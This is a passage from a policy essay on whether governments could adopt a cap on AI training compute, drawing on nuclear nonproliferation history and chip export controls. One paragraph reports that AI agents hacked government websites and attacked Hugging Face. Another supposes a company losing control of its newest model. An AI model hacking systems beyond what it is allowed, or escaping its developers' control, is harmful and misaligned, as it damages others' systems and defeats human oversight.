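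But both governments accepted these costs to win the competition. The United States wanted to keep its lead, and China wanted to depend less on American suppliers. China's choice would also make a cap harder to enforce later, since a large Chinese chip industry would break up the narrow supply chain that inspectors hope to monitor. The record of 2026 is therefore good evidence that governments will accept such costs to hold a rival back, but almost no evidence that they will do so to limit themselves.

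No government has tried a strict cap on AI compute, so the policy isn't certain to fail. But a cap looks out of reach while the US president opposes any global limit, and governments that adopted one would probably face more pressure each year to loosen it. They would keep it only if they feared more capable AI more than they wanted the money from it.

### What a serious incident might change

People who hope for a cap often expect a disaster or near miss to create that fear. Garekar likewise reports that significant safety legislation or global cooperation looks unlikely until major incidents occur. Nuclear history partly supports this idea, but governments did not always respond to shocks by limiting themselves.

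The United States proposed the Baruch Plan less than a year after Hiroshima. Such a proposal would have been unthinkable before the war, but it failed. Two weeks after the bombing, the Soviet government had set up a special committee to build its own bomb, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty came only in 1968, 23 years after Hiroshima. The bombing had shown everyone that the weapon was dangerous and that it worked. An AI system that caused great harm might frighten governments, but one that won a battle or crippled an enemy's power grid would be just as likely to make them want their own.

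India's 1974 test had a quicker effect. Within four years, the members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group had agreed to be much more careful about selling enrichment and reprocessing plants. However, they were restricting what other countries could buy, and none of them had to dismantle a weapon or close a plant. A compute cap would require much more of the leading states.

Controls on computers follow the same pattern. The United States banned imports of Toshiba's products after the submarine scandal, and Congress tightened the limits on computer speed in the 1990s after the sales to Russian laboratories. The November 2026 rule on rented chips came days after Jensen Huang, who had lobbied for the H200 sales, resigned as Nvidia's chief executive amid a scandal that included allegations of Chinese spying, which Beijing denies. Each shock led Washington to withhold more from a rival. Market growth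 began to reverse Congress's tightening after only about two years.

In 2026, according to UA.News, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic hacked government websites in the United States and Australia and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Reports of such behaviour have added to the debate about slowing AI development, but governments have not responded with a binding limit on training. They may have judged the damage too small to justify one, and a disaster that killed many people could prompt a very different response.

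If terrorists caused the disaster using an open model that anyone could already download, governments might reasonably conclude that a cap on new training would not have prevented it, and might police biology laboratories or computer networks instead. The argument for a cap would be much stronger if an AI company lost control of its newest and largest model. Governments would also need to agree quickly on what had happened, which may be difficult if the evidence is on one company's servers.

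Whether governments tighten controls after a crisis could depend on how well they have prepared. Nuclear exporters could act soon after India's 1974 test partly because the Zangger Committee was already working on its trigger list. The nearest equivalents for compute are proposals such as MIRI's draft treaty, which no government has adopted.
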